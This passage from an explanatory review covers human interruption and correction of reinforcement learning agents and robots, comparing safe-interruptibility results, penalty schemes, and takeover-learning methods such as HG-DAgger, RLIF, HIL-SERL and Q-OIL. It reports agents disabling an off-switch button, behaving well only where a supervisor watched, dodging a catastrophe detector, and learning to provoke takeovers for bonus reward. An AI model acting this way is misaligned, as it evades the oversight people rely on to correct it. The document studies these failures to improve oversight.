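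In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in either a simulation or the real task. Before the agent acted in the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary SARSA learned to work in the simulation, where nobody would stop it. An evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that collects the most reward, behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, although it earned less, because it made the faulty reward obvious.

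Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, found a similar split between two deep learning agents. Each had to pass through a corridor where an interruption stopped it half the time, but could take a detour to a button that disabled the interruptions. A2C, an actor-critic agent, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the button only after the researchers recorded the action that took place instead of the one the agent had proposed.

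Ignoring interruptions has a drawback, however. In another of these tasks, drinking whisky earned the agent a small reward but made most of its later movements random. Langlois and Everitt found that the algorithms that left the off-switch alone also drank the whisky, because these algorithms treated the random movements like a supervisor's interruptions and so didn't learn to avoid them.

### What a penalty does to safe interruptibility

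Penalising an agent for being interrupted breaks the condition that interruptions don't change the rewards. Suppose the warehouse operator adds a reward of −1 whenever the robot tries to fetch a box in the rain, and the program attributes that reward to fetching. If the robot cannot detect rain, fetching now earns 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0. Even a robot using Q-learning will stay inside, because sorting earns 0.6. A robot that could detect rain would learn to stay inside only when it was raining, which may be what the operator wants.

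Evans notes in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a set of slides on an early version of the blocking scheme, that the person "interactively defines a new MDP", meaning a new task with its own rewards and consequences. Q-learning still learns the best policy for the task it receives, but that task now includes avoiding the interventions.

The two approaches also need different records. To make an agent ignore an interruption, the program should record the action that took place. But a penalty recorded against that action would punish the safe replacement, so the program has to attach the penalty to the action the agent proposed. The designer therefore has to decide whether pressing the button means that the agent's action is wrong, in which case a penalty makes sense, or only that the user needs to move the agent now, in which case a penalty teaches it something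 false. At the hospital junction, where the designer's reward is wrong, a safely interruptible robot would go left again as soon as the user stopped interfering.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turn avoiding interventions into the agent's explicit goal. When an action looks too risky, a backup policy takes over. For learning purposes, the program treats this as the end of the run and gives the agent a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the agent learns this new task nearly perfectly, it will be nearly as safe as the backup policy, even after the interventions stop. If it learns perfectly, its total reward falls short of any other policy's by at most

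2P / (1 − γ)

where P is the probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.9 the largest possible total is 10. If the best policy had a 5% chance of triggering an intervention, the agent could lose up to 1.0 of that total. An overseer who often blocks good actions can therefore make the agent safe but much less useful.

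A penalty that depends on detection can also encourage the agent to avoid detection instead of harm. In Road Runner, the agent avoided both the block and the penalty by dying in a corner the Blocker didn't recognise. A larger penalty wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent never received the penalty there.

### When penalties teach an agent to do nothing

The Space Invaders agent started on the left of the screen, under one of its barriers. After a person blocked and penalised it for shooting that barrier, it moved to the left of the barrier and stayed there, where shooting was safe. For many games it didn't go near the other two barriers, so the person had no chance to show that shooting those was forbidden too. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

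Huang and Ontañón measured over-caution more directly in their strategy game. They compared blocking invalid orders with penalising them by different amounts. These orders had no effect in the game, so the penalties were meant only to discourage wasted moves.

| Treatment of invalid orders | 4 × 4 map | 10 × 10 map | 16 × 16 map | 24 × 24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
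| Penalty of −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Blocked | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |

The figures are average points per game at the end of training. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of −1 gave no orders to invalid squares and collected nothing. They had found the first reward about as early in training as the other agents, so they had come across the right behaviour. Each reward was only +1, and an untrained agent gives many invalid orders for every useful one, so the agents could easily stop losing points by giving harmless orders that achieved nothing.

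With only four runs per setting, the smaller differences aren't reliable. The average of 30 for a penalty of −0.1, for example, could come from three successful runs and one complete failure. The results on the larger maps are also weak evidence of over-caution, because agents without a penalty did badly there too. Their main problem was probably finding a valid order among the many possible ones. Blocking solved that problem, and it doesn't require choosing a penalty size.

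Where the forbidden action does real damage, a small penalty has its own risk. *OptLayer* (2017) tested four collision penalties on a simulated robot arm:

- At −20, the arm never learned to avoid collisions.
- At −100 and −200, it earned similar rewards, but the larger penalty halved the number of collisions.
- At −1,000, it had fewer collisions but explored less.

*ROSARL* (2023) found the same trade-off in a grid with lava, where large penalties slowed learning and small ones left the agent unsafe. The best penalty also depended on the environment, since an agent that sometimes slipped needed a larger one than an agent that always moved as intended. The paper's algorithm estimates a suitable penalty from experience, so users would not have to guess one.

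A penalty can make an agent too cautious even in places it hasn't visited. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, consider an agent that must walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because a neural network uses many of the same internal features for similar situations, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent gets there.

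Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy that starts with n equally likely actions, the probability of descending is at most e^(−K)/n when the agent first reaches the staircase. K is the total downward push on that probability carried over from the corridor. With ten actions and a K of 3, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.5%. The theorem requires only that descending be worse than the alternatives in the places the agent visits, so it applies even without an explicit penalty. A person's penalties would increase the push. Blocking the action in the corridor prevents the push, because the program then leaves that action out of the update.

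### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required by multiplying the time to judge one observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The rate at which an agent attempts catastrophes can fall sharply during training. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The penalty that makes an agent safer therefore also means that its overseer takes longer to train. For Montezuma's Revenge, where dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year with the algorithms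 of 2017. They suggested letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar places, or starting with an agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes.

A person doesn't have to watch the agent if a program can work out which actions are forbidden, as in many games. Zabounidis and colleagues trained an agent with rules of this kind and taught its network to predict which actions they forbid. When they replaced the rules with the network's predictions, the agent's score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. This makes it easier to use the agent where the rules are unavailable, but somebody must still be able to write them for training. A person would still have to express a user's objection to a particular hospital corridor.

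*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that systems for training robots in the real world generally still rely on an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Some also give a negative reward at the start of a takeover. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. The Blocker learned from a fixed set of decisions, but this agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, so it has a better chance of adapting when the robot finds new ways to fail.

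The person remains as a safety backstop and should have to make fewer corrections, but they must still pay attention the whole time if they have to prevent every accident. They can spend fewer hours watching only if the second agent can reliably call for help or the users can accept an occasional accident.

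## Robots whose user takes over the controls

Somebody who takes over a robot arm has to do the robot's job for a few seconds, whereas the person overseeing the Pong agent only had to stop a forbidden move, and almost any other move would do instead. The program can record when the person taking over the arm stepped in, what the robot had just done and what the person did instead. Designers have built a learning method on each of these records, so one takeover can act as a direct policy change, a negative reward or positive reinforcement.

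### One takeover, four updates

Suppose a robot arm has to put a peg in a hole:

1. The robot moves the peg to just above the hole.
2. It lowers the peg at an angle, and the peg jams against the rim.
3. The user takes over and lifts the peg clear, so that it is upright above the hole again.

The task reward is 1 when the peg goes in and 0 at every other step. The discount factor is 0.99, and all Q-values start at zero.

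*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains the robot to copy the user's action in step 3. The program adds the jammed peg and the user's response, lifting it, to a set of examples, then retrains the policy to predict the user's action in each example. This is imitation learning and uses no rewards. Steps 1 and 2 aren't added to the examples, so the robot learns from the takeover how to get out of a jam, but learns how to avoid one only from the original demonstrations.

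*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises step 2 instead. The jam earns −1 and the other steps earn 0, so with a learning rate of 0.3 the jam's Q-value falls to −0.3. The method uses no task reward and doesn't assume that the lift was a good move. The robot has to find an action above the hole by itself that doesn't lead the user to take over.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) rewards step 3. A bonus of 1 would raise the Q-value of lifting a jammed peg to 0.3 in one update, but Q-OIL adds a much smaller bonus to the task reward, 0.025 for most tasks. It also copies the user's actions a little, so it combines positive reinforcement with a weak direct policy change.

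*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth method, HIL-SERL, which gives the takeover no special reward. The program stores the lift as an ordinary step with a reward of 0 and works out its value from what happens next. If the robot then inserts the peg, the insertion is worth 1, the lift 0.99 and the jam 0.98. Inserting the peg at step 2 would have been worth 1, so the robot eventually learns to avoid the jam although nobody penalised it. However, the difference is only 0.02, and a neural network may need a lot of experience to estimate it reliably.

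The choice between these methods matters most when the user wants something that the task reward leaves out. If the user always steered right at the hospital junction, a robot trained with HG-DAgger would copy them. One trained with RLIF would avoid the left turn that led to takeovers, at least until it had practised long enough without the user to learn that the penalty was gone. One trained with HIL-SERL would learn that going right earns only 0.6 and turn left again. One trained with Q-OIL would probably do the same eventually, because its bonus fades as takeovers become rarer.

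### Copying the user, or practising with the user's help

HG-DAgger's main change to earlier imitation methods was to let the user decide who was in control. Its predecessor, DAgger, makes a weighted random choice at every step between the person's action and the robot's. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a lag in the steering, which makes people overcorrect and give worse examples. In HG-DAgger, the user takes control when the robot enters a situation they consider unsafe, and decides when to hand it back.

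Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Training began with 10,000 examples of human driving, followed by five rounds of corrections with up to 2,000 new examples in each. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy that only copied the original driving had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers consider these numbers too small to prove much.

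The researchers also used the timing of takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the program recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in. The threshold was the average disagreement over the later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as below it. The driver's takeovers had therefore helped to identify where the policy was unreliable.

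A robot that only copies its user is unlikely to do better than the user. HIL-SERL aims to remove that limit. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a classifier gives it a reward of 1 when the camera images show that it has completed the task. The user watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. In each update, the program draws half its examples from the demonstrations and half from the robot's recent experience. According to *UniIntervene++*, takeovers go into both collections, so the robot learns from them more often than from its own moves.

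Luo and colleagues trained robots to assemble parts of a computer motherboard, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, among other tasks. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. On average, their success rate was about twice that of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times faster. The takeovers seem to have been essential for the harder tasks. *UniIntervene++* found that the same kind of learner never succeeded at moving a ring or folding a towel when it had no help during training.

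Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. In two experiments with five tasks each, its success rate averaged 81% and 84%, and the operator controlled the robot for 34% and 54% of the training steps. In a third, its success rate ranged from 98% at pressing a bell to 16% at moving a sandbag. These groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods and may have spent less effort on tuning it, and their tasks differed from those its designers used. Still, the results suggest that not every user can expect the near-perfect success that the designers achieved in two hours.

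### Penalising the moment before a takeover

The case for RLIF is that people are better at spotting mistakes than at correcting them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. Penalising whatever led to the takeover instead discourages the car from getting into that position, even if the driver responds clumsily.

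This works only if the user tends to step in after bad actions. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues built that assumption into an artificial user. It compared its own choice of action with the robot's, using a separate estimate of how good each action was. If its own action was better by more than a set margin, it took over with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise, the probability was 5%. For comparison, another artificial user took over at random.

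The results below are for the least skilled artificial users. A score of 100 is that of a reference expert.

| Task | User's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The walking robot learned to walk properly from a user that could hardly walk. But this user was a good judge of the robot's actions, because its judgment could be much better than its own walking. When Luo and colleagues made that judgment less accurate, the robot also performed worse.

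They also prove a limit on how far the finished robot can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ min(J, U) + δε / (1 − γ)

U is the shortfall of the user's own policy, and J is the shortfall of the policy the user has in mind when judging the robot. The margin that triggers a takeover is δ, and ε is the greater of the rates at which the robot's actions differ from those of the two policies. The limit for imitation uses U instead of the minimum. Suppose U is 5, J is 1, δ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99. The last term is then 2, so the limit is 3 for RLIF and 7 for imitation. A user who judges the robot well but controls it poorly is therefore better off with RLIF, provided they react to each action as assumed.

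RLIF also worked with a real person, an expert operator who trained an arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm reached a 100% success rate in 20 minutes, including resets. In a second task, it learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds of training. So a practised operator's timing can be good enough to train a robot, at least in short tasks.

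### When people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied real takeovers. Eight people, all already familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The tasks involved picking up objects and placing or assembling them. The users watched the arm from two camera angles and corrected it with a SpaceMouse. They were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded over 24 sessions.

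The researchers trained an expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade each moment. These estimates approach 1 near the goal and fall as the number of steps left increases. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. Instead, takeovers followed stretches in which the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. This was true for all eight people and all three tasks.

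The researchers then tested how well different rules predicted takeovers in data they had held back.

| Rule | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at random, as often as people took over | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Predict a takeover when the robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Predict a takeover when recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

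The progress rule was the best, but more than four-fifths of its predictions were still wrong. The version that fitted best predicted a takeover if the estimated value had dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps, so the robot had to lose progress, not just stall.

The participants may have waited for progress to stall partly because of their instructions. The paper describes them as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the researchers may have explained the task to them in those terms.

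The second rule in the table is RLIF's assumption. It does better than chance but describes these eight people poorly. RLIF gives its −1 to the last action before the takeover, and in these data that action was usually no worse than any other. The penalty can still reach the real mistake, because Q-values spread backwards. If the robot always continues in the same way, an action nine steps earlier receives 0.99⁹, or about 91%, of the penalty. But the sensible actions in between receive even more. The robot can learn that they are sensible only by taking them on other occasions without a takeover, which takes more of the user's time.

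Taking over when progress stalls does help RLIF in one way, because standing still then leads to a takeover. Otherwise, a robot trying only to avoid takeovers might learn to stand still, much as agents under heavy penalties learned to do nothing in the strategy game.

### How good the corrections are

The users' corrections were often poor. Depending on the user, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%. After an average takeover action, the expert would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the expert would have, and 30% left the robot further from the goal than before.

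These grades may be too harsh. The expert policy's estimates were probably least accurate in the awkward positions where people took over, because a competent policy rarely gets into them. A person may also have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, and users can't see which plan the robot was learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues think these differences in plan explain why the robot's final policy often preferred a different action. Users also had simplified controls, which let them move and open the gripper but not turn it freely.

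Even so, these people had experience, and beginners would probably do worse. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, had already warned that human teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes and have to adapt to a learner that keeps changing. The new figures give an idea of how large the problem is. It particularly affects HG-DAgger, which treats every takeover as an example to copy.

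### Rewarding a takeover without rewarding the mistake

If takeovers are only a rough guide to the right action, a small bonus for the user's action seems reasonable, because it encourages the robot to try that action and the task reward can later outweigh it. But with an ordinary value update, the bonus also rewards the mistake that led the user to take over.

Leaving aside the task reward for now, if the program records a bonus of 1 when the user lifts the jammed peg, the update passes 0.99 of that bonus back to the jam, which led to the state where the bonus was recorded. The robot therefore learns to jam the peg and, in practice, to provoke takeovers.

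A much smaller bonus can have the same effect. With the task reward included and the usual bonus of 0.025, the lift is worth 0.025 + 0.99 = 1.015. The jam is then worth 0.99 × 1.015, or about 1.005, slightly more than the 1 for inserting the peg. In this example, any bonus above about 0.02 makes jamming the better choice. The lift also puts the peg back above the hole, so the robot can jam it again, creating a reward loop. If the user rescued it every time, this loop would be worth about 1.24.

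Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The task estimate learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic estimate includes the bonus, but takes the value of the next state from the task estimate:

- task estimate: r + γ × (task estimate for the next state)
- optimistic estimate: r + bonus + γ × (task estimate for the next state)

The robot learns to choose actions with high optimistic estimates. The estimate for the lift is still 1.015, so the robot has a reason to copy the user when the peg has jammed. For the jam, the task reward and bonus are both 0, and the task estimate for the next state is 0.99, so the optimistic estimate is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. This is less than the value of inserting the peg, which is 1, so the bonus for the lift no longer gives the robot a reason to jam the peg.

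The size of the bonus also determines how inefficient a user's correction can be before the robot rejects it. A bonus of 0.025 outweighs a detour of about two and a half steps near the goal, or about seven steps when the goal is 100 steps away. For longer detours, the task reward outweighs the bonus. The average bonus also shrinks over time, because the robot earns no bonus when it repeats the user's action itself. If 10 of the 100 recorded lifts came from the user, the average bonus is a tenth of the original.

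Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the failure in a simple grid world. When the robot used a single value estimate, the bonus spread to all the squares it had visited, and it got stuck on its way to the goal. With two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In the simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with a single estimate did worse as the bonus increased.

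### How Q-OIL compared with other methods

Four people each trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, for a total of 48 sessions. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress, but the users' imperfect corrections limited its performance. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available.

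One person trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Across the simulated and real tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with about 30% less human effort. They also used Q-OIL to improve a two-armed robot whose pretrained model turned camera images and instructions into movements. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle in the side pocket of a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the best competing method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, although these two figures come from only ten attempts each.

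The short training time favours methods that learn quickly at first. In *UniIntervene++*'s experiments, the robot took about ten steps per second. At that rate, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes, while HIL-SERL's designers trained their robots for at least an hour. Q-OIL's results therefore show that it makes better use of the first few takeovers, but not that HIL-SERL would still be behind after two hours.

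Q-OIL's advantage also depends on how skilled the user is. When the researchers simulated perfectly skilled users, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the least skilled users, which suggests that it would suit ordinary people best. But everyone whose takeovers the researchers analysed had operated robots before.

### Corrections from beginners

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, did test beginners. Their method is a version of HG-DAgger in which the robot doesn't let go of the controls completely. During a takeover, it carries out a mixture of the two actions:

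(1 − α) × user's action + α × robot's action

The program raises α, the weight given to the robot's action, when the user's and robot's actions point the same way and the robot is in a familiar situation. It lowers α when the user pushes harder. For example, if the user moves the controls fully to the left, which counts as 1, and the robot's own action is 0.5 to the left, then with α at 0.57, the average among the beginners, the arm moves left at 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.715. The program then trains the robot to copy this blended action.

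Kelly and colleagues had avoided sharing control because they thought it would confuse people. Unlike DAgger's coin toss, BlenDAgger changes the amount of sharing smoothly and lets the user get control back by pushing. In a simulated task, the arm took 0.2 seconds to follow the user's command closely with BlenDAgger, compared with 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger.

Fourteen people took part, averaging 0.5 out of 5 for experience controlling a robot arm. The test was split evenly between two tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. Each person did only one task but used both methods. With BlenDAgger, they finished sooner and spent fewer steps intervening. They didn't report a clearly lower workload, though, and the evidence was against any difference in how smooth the robot felt to them.

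Robots trained on the beginners' corrections improved less than those trained on the researchers' own. BlenDAgger improved the robot in all four comparisons (two tasks, with two starting policies each) and beat HG-DAgger in three. In the almond task, HG-DAgger reduced the robot's success rate to 0% with both starting policies. Copying an untrained user's takeovers can therefore destroy skills that a robot already has, so it is important to be able to remove one person's corrections afterwards.

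The difference in controllers, as well as inexperience, may have contributed to the gap between beginners and researchers. In the real-world tasks, the researchers used a virtual-reality controller and the beginners used a SpaceMouse. Smith and colleagues chose the SpaceMouse because it can be easier to learn, but it may also have produced different movements. With the researchers' data, BlenDAgger reached 50% in the almond task and 70% in the cupboard task after five rounds, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger.

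Blending probably helps because it keeps the robot closer to movements it was trained on. Control changed hands 57% more smoothly at the beginning and end of a takeover, and the paths were 14% closer to those in the training data. The exact formula for α seems to matter less. In a simulated coffee task, a fixed half-and-half mixture succeeded in 15% of attempts after three rounds, compared with 27% for the full method and 5% for HG-DAgger.

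### Treating a takeover as a preference

A takeover also shows which action the user rejected. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the robot's proposed action alongside the user's. The robot's policy learns from the task reward, and also moves towards the user's action and away from the rejected one. The user's action only has to be better than the robot's, not the best one available.

As the Q-OIL study shows, the user's action may not be better than the robot's, so a second network decides how strongly to apply each preference. Its target is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between the Q-values of the user's action and the robot's current one. The target is 0.5 if the two actions are equally good, higher if the user's is better, and lower if the robot's is better. Where nobody has intervened, the program trains the network towards 0. With a task reward of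 1 for success, Q-values should differ by at most 1, which would keep the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The robot would therefore give a bad correction less weight but never ignore it.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm. Their tests included SILRI, which learns from the task reward and imitates the user's takeovers. The table gives success rates without human help.

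| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

In a later test on the sandbag task, the operator gave deliberately crude corrections, only moving the arm away from danger without putting it back on course. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Treating the takeover as a preference, as OHP-RL does, therefore limited the damage from poor corrections but didn't remove it.

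Preferences let a user influence how the robot does a task as well as whether it succeeds. In the bell task, the user wanted the arm to come down from above. A robot trained without the preference term tended to move sideways close to the bell, which risked knocking it over. The task reward was the same for both movements, as long as the bell rang.

The robot still needed the task reward. Without it, OHP-RL's success at pressing the bell fell to 34%. HACO, another method that learned from takeovers alone, succeeded 0%, 6% and 4% of the time on the three tasks. A task reward isn't always necessary, since RLIF got a perfect score at peg insertion without one, but the operator there was an expert and the task gave clear signs of failure.

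### Letting a program take over first

Even when each takeover is put to better use, a person still has to control the robot for much of the training. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a program does most of this work, looking for the same thing as the people in the Q-OIL study. It estimates how close the robot is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares its recent progress with an expected rate. Suppose the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for five steps. The shortfall is 0.1, ignoring the discount on older steps. The program multiplies this by the share of the task that remains, so if the robot is at 0.4 on the scale, the risk score is 0.06. If the score gets too high, the program finds a similar failure in its records of past takeovers and moves the robot towards a state close to success that was reached later in that recorded attempt.

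*UniIntervene++*, its successor, replaces the fixed trigger with the learning agent described in the section on Atari games. That agent can leave the robot alone, guide it back to a demonstrated path or run a program written around the structure of the task. At intervals, it withholds help to test what the robot can do by itself. Each paper reports tests on five tasks, some of which differ between the two.

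| Experiment | Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The reduction in human control is much clearer than the improvement in success. The success rates in the first experiment come from 100 attempts per method, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. In the second, UniIntervene succeeded no more often than HIL-SERL, but its users were in control for about a third as many steps. UniIntervene++ trained each robot in 29 to 131 minutes, similar to HIL-SERL's original 1 to 2.5 hours.

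*UniIntervene++* moves some of the human effort to an earlier stage, because somebody has to prepare a task program for each new task, which an untrained user probably couldn't do. Without the program, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks the researchers tested. The robot received help from a person or the program in 56% of the training steps, slightly more than the operator gave with HIL-SERL. The 0.8% figure also leaves out the time a person spends watching.

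Automatic takeovers also change what the robot can learn from its user. Both programs evaluate the robot by its progress on the designer's task, so neither would take over if the robot was about to ring the bell quickly from the side, or deliver a parcel on time past a ward full of sleeping patients.

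## How far a correction spreads and whether it can be undone

A takeover corrects a robot in one situation, but the user usually wants it to act differently in similar situations too. The program needs a way to decide which situations are similar enough. If it includes too many, the correction causes new faults, and somebody has to notice and undo them. Undoing a correction is harder when several people have trained the same robot, because each was reacting to what the others had taught it.

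### Repairing a Super Mario bot

With a policy patch, the user decides where the correction applies. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) planted three faults in the behaviour of a bot that plays the video game Super Mario Bros., then let 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning repair it.

On a poster about the study, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give an example of a repair. The bot keeps running to the right when an enemy is near, but the user wants it to kill the enemy.

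1. The user asks why the bot ran right. The program answers with a sentence template: the enemy's horizontal distance is in band b3 and a certain square is empty, so running is safe and makes progress through the level.
2. The user asks why the bot didn't jump on the spot. The program answers that jumping is worse in the long run and makes the bot more likely to die.
3. The user fills in the same template with a correction. They choose the relevant features (a horizontal distance of b3 and a vertical distance of b2), a better action (jumping on the spot) and a goal (killing an enemy).
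4. The bot practises in a small test area, where it earns a reward only for achieving that goal.
5. The program patches the result into every situation in which both features have the chosen values.

The user can then question the repaired bot. It now jumps, and the program reports that it would run right if the vertical distance were "no", which presumably means there is no enemy to measure. The answer gives the user some idea of where the patch stops applying.

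This repair combines a direct policy change with positive reinforcement. The bot is rewarded for killing enemies only in the test area, so it has no incentive to hunt them elsewhere in the level. At the hospital junction, the old behaviour returned when the user left, but it shouldn't here because the patch replaces the original choice wherever it applies.

Each patch took 5 to 30 seconds. The bot finished the level in 12 of 13 cases, and repairs took 24.67 minutes on average. If one patch per fault had been enough, patching would have taken at most a minute and a half, so people probably spent most of their time finding the faults and deciding what to change.

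However, a bot can finish a level without playing as the user wanted. Some participants couldn't make all the changes they wanted, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi think users should be able to build their own goals from anything on the screen. The method also needs a bot that already plays reasonably well, since patches suit small adjustments better than a change of overall style. The study shows that untrained people can make these repairs, but with 13 participants and one game, it gives only a rough idea of how often they would succeed elsewhere.

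### When a patch covers too much

Suppose the Mario user had chosen only the horizontal distance. The bot would jump on the spot whenever an enemy was at distance b3, even one on a ledge far above. If that enemy couldn't move any closer, the features would stay the same after each jump and the bot might keep jumping until time ran out. If vertical distance has five possible values, leaving it out makes the patch apply to five times as many combinations of features. Choosing too many features makes the patch too narrow. If the user had also specified the empty square, the original fault would remain wherever that square contained a brick.

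The hospital patch, "never turn left at this junction after ten at night", has the same weakness. The robot would take the slow route all day if the patch left out the time, and would never turn left anywhere after ten if it left out the junction. A user watching the robot at the junction at eleven at night might not notice either mistake, because all three versions of the patch would make it behave the same way.

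*Interactive Explanations* acknowledges that patches can also contradict one another. If one patch makes the bot jump when an enemy is at a certain distance and another makes it run when a certain square is empty, both apply when the two conditions occur together.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let users edit the entire policy of an agent that was a partner in a cooking game. Reinforcement learning had produced the policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a probability for each action. The tree for one kitchen had only two endings, and the tree for the other had three. A tree with two endings has only one question, so changing an ending changes the agent's behaviour in every situation with the same answer to that question. Users could limit the change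 by adding questions, up to a total of 16 endings.

Ten of the 50 participants edited the tree between games. In one kitchen, their scores improved over four games, and their best scores were higher than those of people whose agents kept the original tree. In the other, their scores fell after the first game and later recovered, but did not improve significantly overall. Unintended effects of the edits might explain the drop, although Paleja and colleagues suggest that the players were still learning to work with their partner. The editor's usability ratings ranged from good to poor and averaged 58. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in the kitchen where editing helped, so this kind of correction may not suit everyone.

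A correction can spread too far even when the user hasn't written a rule. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) considers robots that infer what people want from being pushed. Somebody who pushes an arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup slightly, and the robot could learn to prefer the tilt as well. In the paper's solution, the robot assumes that each push is meant to change one feature, works out which is most likely, and ignores the rest. A user who wants two changes can still make them one after the other.

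### Rules that fade and rules with exceptions

A broad correction saves the user work. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared rules with advice about single states in Mountain Car, using simulated users. A user who gave advice for each state had to intervene 254 times on average, while another needed only two rules, which amounted to pushing the car in the direction it was already moving. The agents learned about equally well. In a simulated driving task, two rules replaced 232 separate pieces of advice. The researchers didn't measure how long a person would take to think of a rule, so the time saved is probably less than the counts suggest.

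They also tested what happens when an agent keeps mistaken advice for single states. The simulated user was right about 95% of the time, a figure taken from an earlier trial with people. At that rate, about 13 of 255 stored recommendations would be wrong. An agent that always followed stored advice did well at first, but got worse as the mistakes accumulated, until it could no longer build enough speed to climb the hill. A mistaken rule could do more damage than a mistake about one state, because a rule covers more states.

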